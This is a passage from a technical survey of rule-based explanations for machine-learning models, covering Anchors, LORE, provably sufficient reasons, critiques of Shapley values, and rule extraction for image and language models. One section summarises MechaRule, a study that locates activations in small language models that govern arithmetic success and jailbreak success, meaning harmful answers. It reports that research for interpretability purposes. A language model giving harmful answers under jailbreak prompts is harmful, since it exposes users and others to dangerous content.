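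Unlike Anchors, LORE needs no bins, because its tree sets the thresholds. Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE's rules had similar precision to those from Anchors and consistently higher coverage. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which proposes a competing method, objects that LORE's generated data depart from the original distribution and that its rules tend to be overcomplicated. The first objection is sound, since random changes to single features can produce applicants who don't exist. The second is less consistent with LORE's results on German credit data, where the factual rules averaged about two conditions. According to *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), the maintained version of LORE can produce rules that put an input in two categories of the same feature at once, and in rare cases it returns no counterfactual rule.

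### Long rules near a decision boundary

An anchor can be very short for an easy decision but may need most of the input for a borderline one. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts with a probability of just 57% that a man earns more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction has nine conditions: he is a white, married, male high-school graduate from the United States, aged 29 to 37, with a blue-collar job, a low capital loss and the relationship status "husband". Almost any change to these values alters the prediction, so a shorter rule would not be precise enough.

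The rule is correct, but a reader learns little from it except that the case was close. It is not an extreme example. Siala and colleagues repeated the 2018 set-up with four models on each of three datasets, and the longest anchor in each of the twelve combinations had 12 to 17 conditions.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable for such inputs, although readers may still apply it too widely. A counterfactual rule seems an even better fit, because a small change is enough to cross a nearby boundary and can be described in a few words. Lowering the precision threshold also shortens the rule but allows more exceptions. If the lender reports the lower precision, a short rule that holds 85% of the time may be more useful than a nine-condition rule that applies to almost nobody.

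### Conflicts between anchors and between runs

Ribeiro and colleagues expect few conflicts between anchors, both because anchors are precise and because their selection method favours anchors that overlap little. They suggest warning the user if two anchors do conflict, and perhaps raising the precision threshold. A higher threshold should make conflicts rarer, but it usually reduces coverage.

Siala and colleagues found conflicting anchors in all twelve of their combinations. The share of opposing pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the recidivism data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the loan data. These conflicts are logically possible, but some may never arise in practice. They also compared the anchors of every validation input, whereas a reader would see a small selection. The results refute the idea that precise anchors are nearly always logically compatible,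 but they don't show how often a reader of ten selected anchors would meet a contradiction.

Anchors and LORE can each give the same applicant different rules from one run to the next, because both depend on random samples. If two candidate conditions differ in precision by less than the tolerance, chance may decide which one the search keeps.

Guidotti and colleagues measured this by running each method ten times on the same inputs and comparing the features in the resulting rules. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. Rule B and the income-and-loan-size rule share one feature, income, out of three in total, so they score 1/3. With a support vector machine on German credit data, Anchors scored 0.32 on average and LORE 0.82. The scores were much closer with the same type of model on the recidivism data,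 at 0.70 for Anchors and 0.71 for LORE.

An average of 0.32 means a typical pair of runs agreed about as little as those two loan rules do. Both rules may be valid, but an applicant who compared them would reasonably wonder which one was the reason for the refusal. A smaller tolerance and more queries reduce the disagreement caused by sampling. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the choice between equally good rules stays arbitrary.

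### Altered inputs and real ones

Anchors certifies its rules on altered inputs that may be unrealistic. For text, one remedy is the language-model option in Alibi, which produces more natural sentences than replacing words with a placeholder but takes much more computation.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, studied Anchors on linear text classifiers, for which the important words are already known. They note that the standard code looks for the shortest anchor, while the published method looks for the one with the highest coverage, because measuring coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts. The code also replaces each word outside the anchor with a placeholder, with probability ½, where the published method inserts similar words. The placeholder's one advantage is that it makes the method simple enough to analyse.

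If the classifier ignores the placeholder, replacing a word is the same as deleting it. Suppose the text contains word $j$ $m_j$ times, the anchor keeps $a_j$ of these, and each occurrence adds $w_j$ to a score that starts at $\lambda_0$. The classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The altered texts then have an average score $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$ of

$$\mu_A=\lambda_0+\sum_j w_j\,\frac{m_j+a_j}{2}\qquad \sigma_A=\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(m_j-a_j)}$$

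and Lopardo and colleagues show that the anchor's precision is approximately $\Phi(\mu_A/\sigma_A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping a word with a positive weight raises the average and reduces the spread, so it makes a positive prediction more secure.

The anchor for a four-word text can be calculated exactly. Suppose "great" has a weight of 3, "fine" has a weight of 1, "slow" and "noisy" have weights of −1 each, and $\lambda_0=0$. If no word has to be kept, 56% of the altered texts are positive. Always keeping "fine" raises this to 62.5%, keeping "slow" lowers it to 50%, and keeping "great" raises it to 100%. The shortest anchor is therefore "great", the word with the largest weight.

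The proof offers less assurance than this suggests. It covers an idealised version of Anchors that checks every possible rule, and a classifier that can be explained without Anchors. The guaranteed limit on the approximation error is also very loose. Even if all words have equally large weights and occur equally often, it is $7.15/\sqrt{d}$ for a text with $d$ different words. This is 72 percentage points for 100 different words, and reducing it to 5 points would take over 20,000. Lopardo and colleagues say the approximation is good in practice, so the support for it is mainly empirical.

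Another remedy is to leave the altered inputs as they are and check the finished rule on real ones. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, set aside some of the data for this purpose. If a rule covers $n$ of these cases and the model gives the stated prediction for $k$ of them, its fidelity bounds are

$$\left[\frac{k}{n+1},\ \frac{k+1}{n+1}\right]$$

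These are the values the rule's precision would take if one more case went against it or in its favour. They are 97.4% and 98.0% for rule B, with 147 refusals among 150 applicants, and 95.2% and 100% for rule C, with 20 out of 20. C's interval is wider because C has less evidence, but readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. By the earlier calculation, the data on C only support a precision of at least 86% at 95% confidence.

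Alkhatib and colleagues used these bounds to compare Anchors with association rules, which they made by recombining the conditions found by Anchors. Over 12 datasets, the association rules had significantly narrower intervals when every rule counted equally. On a bank-marketing dataset, the average width was 0.01 for association rules and 0.38 for Anchors. The width is $1/(n+1)$ for a rule that covers $n$ cases, so it is 1 for a rule that covers none and 0.5 for a rule that covers one. An average of 0.38 means that many of the 118 anchors covered hardly any real customers.

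Weighting each rule by its coverage reduced the average width for Anchors on that dataset to 0.002, so most customers came under a few broad rules with plenty of evidence. Anchors also covered nearly every case in all 12 datasets, whereas the association rules left up to 40% of cases without a rule. Anchors looks good overall, but some customers still receive a narrow rule with little evidence behind it. A lender could count the real cases behind each anchor and withhold anchors with too few.

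### Faster and less dependent on bins

Anchors was still a common baseline for attribution methods in 2026, according to Sarpong and Commey. Methods developed since Anchors was introduced have improved parts of it. Lopardo and colleagues mention Minimal Sufficient Rules, a 2022 method by Amoukou and Brunel that resembles Anchors for tabular data but handles continuous features without dividing them into bins and can also explain models that predict a number.

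Speed has become a greater concern as models have grown. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took a few seconds to a few minutes. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that Anchors can now take several hours for one input in some settings, and every query to a commercial language model also costs money.

MAnchors uses fewer queries by reusing earlier searches. Each time it explains an input from scratch, it stores a broad, imprecise rule from partway through the search. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces the conditions of the stored rule with the closest matching features of the new input. It then continues the usual search, adding conditions until the rule passes the precision test. For example, if it has stored "income below 30,000" for one applicant, the search for a similar applicant can start with that condition instead of the empty rule. On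 the language model Llama 3 8B, reusing rules made explanations 8.74 times faster and reduced the number of samples by 87%.

Starting the search from adapted conditions brings back part of the weakness that beam search was meant to remove. The final rule has to build on those conditions, so a search that starts from "a missed payment" can't arrive at the rule about income and loan size, even though that rule covers more applicants. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping adapted conditions that contribute little, but a missed payment adds a lot to precision and would probably stay. The rule an applicant receives may then depend on which applicants' predictions the lender explained earlier, a source of variation the original method does not have.

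## Can a rule be proved sufficient for a prediction?

A rule can be proved sufficient for a prediction if the model can be written as a set of logical constraints. A satisfiability solver can then search for a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible input, which sampling can't prove.

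A sufficient reason is a rule of this kind with nothing to spare. For a model $f$ and an input $v$, it is a set $S$ of features such that

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v)$$

and no smaller set contained in $S$ has the same property. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. "Nothing to spare" means that every condition in this rule is needed, but a different sufficient reason for the same prediction may have fewer conditions.

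### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the input's value and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses the solver to check whether the prediction can now change. If so, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature free.

The function $f$ = ($a$ and $b$) or $c$ predicts "true" when all three inputs are true. If the algorithm frees $a$ and then $b$, the prediction can't change, because $c$ is still true. Freeing $c$ as well would allow the prediction to become "false", so $c$ stays fixed and the reason is {$c$}. If the algorithm frees $c$ first, $a$ and $b$ still guarantee the prediction, but it can then free neither of them, so the reason is {$a$, $b$}.

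Four of the six possible orders give {$c$}, and the two that begin with $c$ give {$a$, $b$}. If all eight inputs are equally likely, {$c$} covers 1/2 of them and {$a$, $b$} covers 1/4. Both rules are proved sufficient, and the algorithm does not favour the broader one. One pass is always enough, because freeing more features can only add possible counterexamples, so a feature that was needed early in the pass is still needed at the end.

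Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, apply this to boosted trees. Their small example sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree with a single test, and the class with the highest score wins. A bear gives milk, which brings its mammal score to 0.3615. No other class can score more than 0.2853, so "gives milk" is sufficient by itself for the prediction "mammal".

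The reptile prediction for a pit viper is harder to guarantee, since the reptile score never exceeds 0.0290. The rule has to keep the other classes' scores below the reptile score, which takes six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Anchors returned only four: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

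### Checking anchors against every possible input

Ignatiev and colleagues then audited Anchors on five datasets. They trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class, ran Anchors on every distinct input, and had a solver search for a counterexample to each rule. When the solver found one, their program repaired the rule by running the deletion algorithm on the whole input, trying to delete the features outside the anchor first to keep as much of the anchor as possible. The program also shortened the few valid anchors that had unnecessary conditions.

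| Data | Inputs | Anchors with a counterexample | Mean length, Anchors | Mean length, sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are less damning than they look, because an anchor is only required to have high precision under a perturbation distribution, and a precision of 95% allows for exceptions. Rule B from the loan example (low income and a missed payment) would fail this audit because the model approves 3 of the 150 applicants the rule covers. A single counterexample also doesn't show whether a rule fails once in a million inputs or half the time.

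In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimate how many inputs break each rule. Their models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, and they checked anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The anchors' reported precision averaged about 0.99. Over all possible inputs, the estimated precision differed from the reported one by an average of 0.13 on the lending data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on income. Since the reported figures were mostly too high, the typical income anchor was correct about 65% of the time.

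Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, because the count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including ones no real person has, whereas Anchors takes its altered values from actual data. The gap therefore reflects both the difference in distribution and any error in Anchors' own estimates, and a lender can't assume that an anchor's reported precision carries over to unusual applicants. Among inputs close to the explained one, which differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gap still averaged 0.08 for lending, 0.20 for income and 0.21 for recidivism.

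### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A path in a decision tree is always sufficient for its prediction, since every input that follows it reaches the same leaf. It may still contain conditions that the prediction doesn't need.

The function ($a$ and $b$) or $c$ shows why better training can't always prevent this. If a tree tests $c$ first, the path on which $a$ and $b$ are true also includes the unnecessary condition "$c$ is false". If it tests $a$ first, the path "$a$ is false, $c$ is true" needs only its second condition, and the same happens with $b$. The sufficient reasons {$c$} and {$a$, $b$} can both hold for the same input, but each input follows only one path, so some path must include a condition that only separates it from another path.

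Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path can have arbitrarily many more conditions than its prediction needs, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. They also found that, in trees with a depth of at most six, the share of paths with at least one redundant condition ranged from 0% to 86% across the 30 datasets they report. It was 73% on the lending data, where the affected paths accounted for 80% of all possible inputs. The average share of features that an affected path could lose ranged from 17% to 45% across datasets.

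Removing these conditions is easy. A set of fixed features guarantees the prediction if every path to a different prediction conflicts with at least one of them, so an algorithm only has to check the leaves. This took 0.06 seconds per tree on average. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if "interpretable" means giving succinct explanations. Their results support the milder conclusion that anyone who shows people a path should trim it first. In trees this shallow, trimming usually removes only one or two conditions.

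### What a proof costs

Proofs are unusually fast for trees and can take far longer for neural networks. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. (In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly rule out all counterexamples for every network.

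The proof converts a formula with many yes-or-no variables into a network whose output reaches 1 if and only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking every rule would therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result also covers m-of-n rules such as those TREPAN extracts.

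This is a worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. In the audit by Ignatiev and colleagues, checking an anchor against boosted trees took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is harder than finding one with no unnecessary conditions. On the German credit data, finding the shortest reason took 63 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds for repairing an anchor, and reduced the mean length from 9.0 conditions to 6.3.

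Those rules are also long for a person to read. Excluding every exception, however far-fetched, takes conditions on nine of the 21 features, and an applicant may well prefer the two-condition anchor that is usually right. Restricting the solver to realistic inputs would shorten some of these rules, but someone has to specify which inputs are realistic.

Size is a more serious problem for networks. The networks in the counting study had only about 25 neurons per layer, yet the largest logical translation had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) still lists scaling to complex models among the main difficulties of logic-based explanation. Another difficulty is that the method needs a complete logical description of the model, which the owner of a proprietary model may not provide.

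Proving rules one by one also can't produce a complete description of a network with numerical outputs. Wurm proves that if a finite set of consistent rules determines the exact output of a ReLU network for every input, that output must be constant. If the output varies, there is a small box of inputs in which each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs slightly inside that box gives a different network that obeys all the same rules. A lender who only wants to describe refusals and approvals doesn't face this limit, because the rules don't have to determine the exact score.

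### Relaxing the requirements

Rules can be shorter if they are allowed some exceptions. A probabilistic reason must guarantee the prediction for at least a chosen share of the inputs it covers, rather than all of them. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, fixing $a$ alone makes the prediction true in three of the four remaining cases. At a threshold of 75%, {$a$} can therefore replace {$a$, $b$}, which doubles the coverage but allows an exception in one of the four cases.

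This resembles an anchor, except that the precision comes from counting inputs of the encoded model instead of sampling them. Counting exceptions is harder than finding one, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter. The deletion algorithm also no longer guarantees a rule that can't be shortened. Adding a condition can lower a rule's precision, so removing two conditions may leave a rule that meets the threshold even when removing either one alone does not, and a single pass that tests one condition at a time can miss that shorter rule.

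A sufficient reason can still have low coverage. Taken literally, it fixes the applicant's exact income, say 24,000, which hardly anybody else earns. For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this by writing conditions in terms of the thresholds the trees already use. For other models, one can widen each condition into a range until the solver finds a counterexample.

Suppose a lender adds each applicant's income in thousands to their years in the same job and refuses anyone whose total is 40 or less. One applicant earns 24,000 and has 6 years in the job. Widening the income first gives the rule "income at most 34,000 and at most 6 years in the job". Widening the years first gives "income at most 24,000 and at most 16 years in the job". Both rules hold without exception, and neither can be widened further without admitting exceptions. A widened rule is still provably sufficient, but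 finding it takes more calls to the solver, and the choice between such rules is arbitrary.

Widening only helps if there is some room around the input. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) uses topology to describe when there is. If each class consists of regions that small boxes can fill, every input has a rule, apart from a negligible set of edge cases such as points exactly on a decision boundary. A linear classifier meets this condition, and so does any majority vote among classifiers that meet it. A function that gives 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones does not, because every interval contains both. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers used in practice meet the condition. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because the theorem sets no minimum coverage, and a rule that applies to one applicant in a billion would satisfy it.

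A third relaxation requires only that a rule have no exceptions in a sample, rather than a proof over all inputs. Checking this takes only the model's predictions, not access to its internals. CovAXp, proposed by Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, compares the explained input with every sampled case that got a different prediction and lists the features in which the two differ. A rule excludes such a case if it contains at least one feature from that case's list, so a valid rule needs a feature from every list. Finding the smallest such set of features is computationally hard. CovAXp first tries features that exclude many of the remaining cases, and ensures that no condition in the final rule is redundant. The rule may still not be the shortest possible. In one worked example it has four conditions, although a rule with three would also be valid.

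In tests with random forests on 35 datasets, CovAXp's rules averaged 2.48 conditions, close to the 2.36 of the shortest possible rules, while Anchors' rules averaged 4.16. CovAXp took 0.11 seconds per rule, while Anchors averaged about a minute and sometimes hit the ten-minute limit. But CovAXp's rules were narrower, with an average class recall of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for Anchors.

CovAXp's precision of 100%, compared with 97% for Anchors, is much less impressive than it looks, because it builds each rule to have no exceptions in the same sample that Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues used to measure precision.

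Users can shorten the rules further by lowering the required true negative rate. With this rate set to 0.96, the average for Anchors, CovAXp produced shorter rules than Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets. But a rule that covers few cases can reach that rate and still be imprecise.

### Do Shapley values rank the wrong features?

Sufficient reasons also provide a way to check feature attributions. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can mislead people because they sometimes rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The problem they describe affects even exact Shapley values, so better approximations in tools such as SHAP would not fix it.

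Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, but a simple function of four such features also shows the effect. The output is 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is on, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are off, the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason is that features 2, 3 and 4 are off. Feature 1 is irrelevant because switching it on would leave the output at 0.

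If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/16, or 0.1875, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\frac{11}{64}\approx 0.172 \qquad \phi_2=\phi_3=\phi_4=-\frac{23}{192}\approx -0.120$$

The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value because the formula also averages over situations in which some of the other features are unknown. If nothing else is known, learning that feature 1 is off doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Once features 2, 3 and 4 are known to be off, learning this doesn't change the expected output.

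*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist with arbitrarily many variables. An earlier critique, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), argues that the mathematical properties of Shapley values may not match what people expect from an explanation. This argument doesn't use the concept of sufficient reasons.

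In this example, a reader could use the signs of the Shapley values to find the right three features, but this does not work in general. Feature 1 has a positive value, so it pushed the output towards 1, while the other three pushed it towards the actual prediction of 0. Keeping only the features that supported the prediction would therefore give the right three. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly 0, which has no sign, while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

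Another fair reply is that the two methods measure different things. Shapley values describe how the expected prediction shifts as feature values become known, and feature 1 does shift it. Relevance ignores how likely the inputs are, so a feature can count as relevant because of one combination that never occurs in practice. On this view, the examples show only that Shapley values do not rank features by relevance, and Lundberg and Lee never claimed they did. The difference still matters to someone who wants a different outcome, because they would naturally start with the top-ranked feature, and in this example changing it would not alter the prediction.

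The proofs don't show how often this happens in trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research. If a solver can handle the model, a user can partly check a ranking by computing one sufficient reason. Every feature in that reason is relevant, but a missing feature may still be relevant because it belongs to another reason, as $c$ does when the algorithm returns {$a$, $b$}.

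## Can rules explain models of images, text and language?

The loan rules are readable because everybody knows what "income below 30,000" means. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives 150,528 of them. "The red value of pixel 40,112 is above 140" is a valid predicate, but nobody could connect it with a dog. Words are easier to read, but a language model turns them into activations, the numbers its layers compute, which have no labels. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that almost no interpretable rule-based system suits text or images, because there are too many possible features. Methods for such models must therefore find readable predicates before they look for rules.

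### Words and image segments

For text, Anchors uses the presence of a word as a predicate. For the review "This movie is not bad", it returns the rule that if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model predicts positive. Predicates can also describe a word's context. Ribeiro and colleagues used such predicates to explain why a grammar tagger labels "play" as a noun after a determiner such as "a" and as a verb after a particle such as "to".

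The "not bad" rule ignores word order. "The plot was not clear and the acting was bad" contains both words, but a good classifier would label it negative. The search can't find this exception because it tests only variants of the original review, in which "not" always comes directly before "bad". Longer anchors are even harder to interpret. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, the anchor for a positive restaurant review is "great, not, bad, fine", with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 12%. The list doesn't show whether "not" modified "bad" or "fine".

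For images, the method divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each predicate requires one patch to stay unchanged, and the method covers the patches outside the rule with part of another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photo that the Inception-V3 network had classified as a beagle, and the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still classified the image as a beagle with more than 90% confidence when those parts appeared underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. The prediction therefore didn't require the dog's legs or a plausible background.

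Anchors can also expose shortcuts. A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" when asked what animal a photo showed. The anchor was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

An image anchor is much less useful than a tabular one for predicting what the model will do with a new input. Its predicates are patches of one photograph. Other photographs don't contain those patches, so a reader can't check whether the rule applies to them. Rules therefore lose much of the advantage over attributions that they have on tabular data.

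### Concepts that apply to any picture

*Beyond Attribution* introduced UnCLE, a framework that supplies existing methods, including Anchors and LORE, with predicates that a reader can check, such as "the picture contains a wheel". One model extracts concepts, such as the objects in a picture or the topics in a review. A generative model then alters the input, for example by repainting a photo without the child or rewriting a review to remove praise for the acting. The existing method runs its usual search for a rule on these inputs. In automatic checks, an average of 96.8% of the altered inputs met the requirements.

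Across the models and datasets tested, concepts raised the average coverage of Anchors rules by 11.2 percentage points and their precision by 13.0 points. For LORE, coverage rose by 9.5 points and precision by 10.6. For film reviews classified by the language model DeepSeek-V3, the coverage of Anchors rules rose from 4.7% to 23.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about pictures, precision rose from 75.4% to 93.1%.

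Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Anchors normally uses a precision threshold of 95%, but its rules without concepts reached only 84.3% for one of the image classifiers. Either many rules missed the threshold or the test inputs differed from those used in the search.

The developers also tested UnCLE on 18 graduate students who knew machine learning but not explanation methods. Each student saw a photo, the model's prediction and either an UnCLE rule or a set of concept-based attributions from a method called EAC. The student then judged whether the model would give the same label to five altered versions of the photo. In a second task, the rules came from LORE, and the students judged whether the label would change.

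| | Attributions | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same label: share of "yes" answers | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Same label: "yes" answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Different label: share of "yes" answers | 29.3% | 36.1% |
| Different label: "yes" answers that were correct | 82.8% | 97.0% |

Each task had 900 judgments (18 students, ten photos and five versions of each). If half the judgments followed each kind of explanation, the difference between 63.9% and 72.0% is of borderline statistical significance, even on the generous assumption that each student's answers are independent. The 14-point difference in the other task is more convincing. Both explanations used concepts, so the study compares rules with attributions and doesn't show whether people do better with concepts than with image patches.

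Concept rules also depend on the models that extract the concepts. If the extraction model never outputs "snow in the background", no rule can show that a classifier identifies huskies by the snow. Generating the altered images also takes time, and UnCLE was less faithful than simpler methods when time was limited.

Another way to get concepts is to take them from the network being explained. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe NeSyFOLD, which does this for convolutional networks. Each filter in such a network responds to a certain visual pattern wherever it occurs. NeSyFOLD runs the training images through the network and records whether each filter in the last convolutional layer is active, using a separate threshold for each filter. A rule learner then finds rules such as "if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not, the class is kitchen".

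To replace the numbers with names, NeSyFOLD takes the images that activate a filter most strongly and compares the active regions with objects people outlined by hand. It then names the filter after the object with the greatest overlap. This produces rules such as "if the image contains a bed and a pillow but no sink, it shows a bedroom". A special training procedure that concentrates each class on a few filters often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller without lowering accuracy or fidelity.

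The names can mislead, because the best match may still be poor. Suppose a filter responds to a region of 100 pixels, the outlined bed also covers 100, and they share 40. Together they cover 160 pixels, so the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%. If no other object overlaps more, the filter is called "bed", although most of the region it responds to lies outside the bed. Many units in neural networks also respond to several unrelated things, so one name may be incomplete.

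Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, spread information across the whole network and have no such filters. NeSyViT, a related method, therefore removes the last layer and trains a new one whose units are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Its rules describe the altered network, which may use different evidence from the original. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it shows no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This may separate bathrooms from the other rooms in the dataset, but the rule would also classify any other image without those objects as a bathroom, including outdoor scenes.

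Learned units are easiest to name when their possible meanings are known in advance. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains an image network together with logical formulas on three-by-three grids of handwritten digits, where each digit stands for X, O or a blank. After training, the researchers check which symbol each output unit responds to and write that symbol into the formulas. This would be harder with photographs, which have no short list of possible contents.

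### MechaRule and the activations of language models

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) try to connect rules with the activations inside a language model. Their method, MechaRule, finds single activations that a behaviour depends on and learns a rule for when each one matters. They tested it on arithmetic with numbers up to 299 and on jailbreaking, which means altering prompts to get harmful answers from a model. The models were Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B, all small by 2026 standards.

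For arithmetic, MechaRule starts with problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong. Another language model compares them and proposes predicates such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". The researchers add a few of their own. A rule learner then combines the predicates into rules that separate the successes from the failures.

MechaRule next ablates activations, which here means replacing them with their average values while the model generates its answer. Sovrano and colleagues call an activation an agonist if ablating it changes the outcome for at least 20% of the prompts that satisfy the rule, or at least 20% of those that don't.

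A quick approximate method narrows down the candidates, but the main arithmetic runs still had about 43,000. MechaRule therefore ablates activations in groups. It drops groups that have little effect, splits the others in two and tests both halves. If only one of 1,024 activations matters and its effect shows up whenever its group is ablated, this takes 21 tests instead of 1,024, with one for the whole group and two at each of the ten splits.

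The search can miss an activation whose effect disappears when others are ablated with it. Testing every candidate found 1,198 agonists, and the search found 791 of them (66%) with 2.14% as many ablations. It found 129 of the 133 strongest, which changed the outcome for at least half of the prompts. It found 766 of the 972 activations that a success depends on, but only 25 of the 226 whose ablation turns a failure into a success.

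Finally, MechaRule learns a rule for each agonist it finds. Such a rule might be "if the result is between 175 and 200, ablating this activation changes the answer from right to wrong". In the table, a good rule has a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 on held-out prompts, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. In the jailbreaking rows, success means a harmful answer.

| Task | Model | Success rate | Agonists found | With a good rule | Successes reversed | Failures reversed |
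|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaking | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

Of the 1,749 agonists, 399 (23%) have a good rule. The share ranges from 84% for Qwen2-7B on arithmetic to 3% for GPT-J-6B on jailbreaking. For most of these activations, MechaRule can show that they matter but can't predict well when they do.

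The reversal figures are less impressive than they look because they count every prompt for which at least one of the single ablations changes the outcome. No single ablation does so for all of them. If 20 activations each changed the outcome for an independent 20% of prompts, at least one would work for 98.8% of prompts. Every run found at least 40 such activations. In practice their effects overlap, so a figure near 100% isn't guaranteed. For GPT-J-6B on arithmetic, the figure covers only the 2% of problems that the model could solve.

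Sovrano and colleagues also checked whether the initial rules help to find the activations. When they shuffled the outcomes before learning those rules, the number of agonists with a good rule fell from 399 to 124. When they grouped prompts by the similarity of the model's activations instead of by rules, the number was 342. Meaningful groups of prompts are therefore important, but forming them with rules yields only about 17% more agonists with a good rule than grouping by similarity.

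*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules to describe another part of a language model, the attention layers, which move information between words. Relatively simple rules approximated some features in these layers reasonably well, but other features were hard to describe concisely.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules. *Causality by Abstraction* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to describe simulators whose inputs and outputs change over time. Its method, ruleXplain, restricts GPT-4.1 to a fixed vocabulary of trends and phases. A typical rule is "if one input rises slowly while the other stays low, the output peaks some time later", with a time window for each part.

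The method finds 20 different input series that produce nearly the same output and picks a few representative ones. GPT-4.1 receives these without the variables' meanings and writes a set of rules. It then generates a new input series that follows the rules, and the simulator computes the output. If the output differs too much from the target, GPT-4.1 revises the rules and tries again. The researchers also add hints by hand, such as that the inputs should not oscillate.

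Biswas and colleagues tried this on an epidemic simulator, which turns testing rates into daily infections, and on a building simulator, which turns temperature and sunlight into a supermarket's electricity use. In both cases, GPT-4.1 matched the target output much better with the rules than without them. On the epidemic simulator, the rules also helped with two new infection curves. Reversing some of the rules there made the match clearly worse, which is good evidence that their content matters.

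The test shows that GPT-4.1 can use the rules to construct an input that works, but it does not measure precision, which is how often the predicted output follows when a rule's conditions hold. This is easy to check with a simulator, by running many random inputs that satisfy the conditions. Biswas and colleagues also did not compare their method with other rule learners.

### Automata and equations

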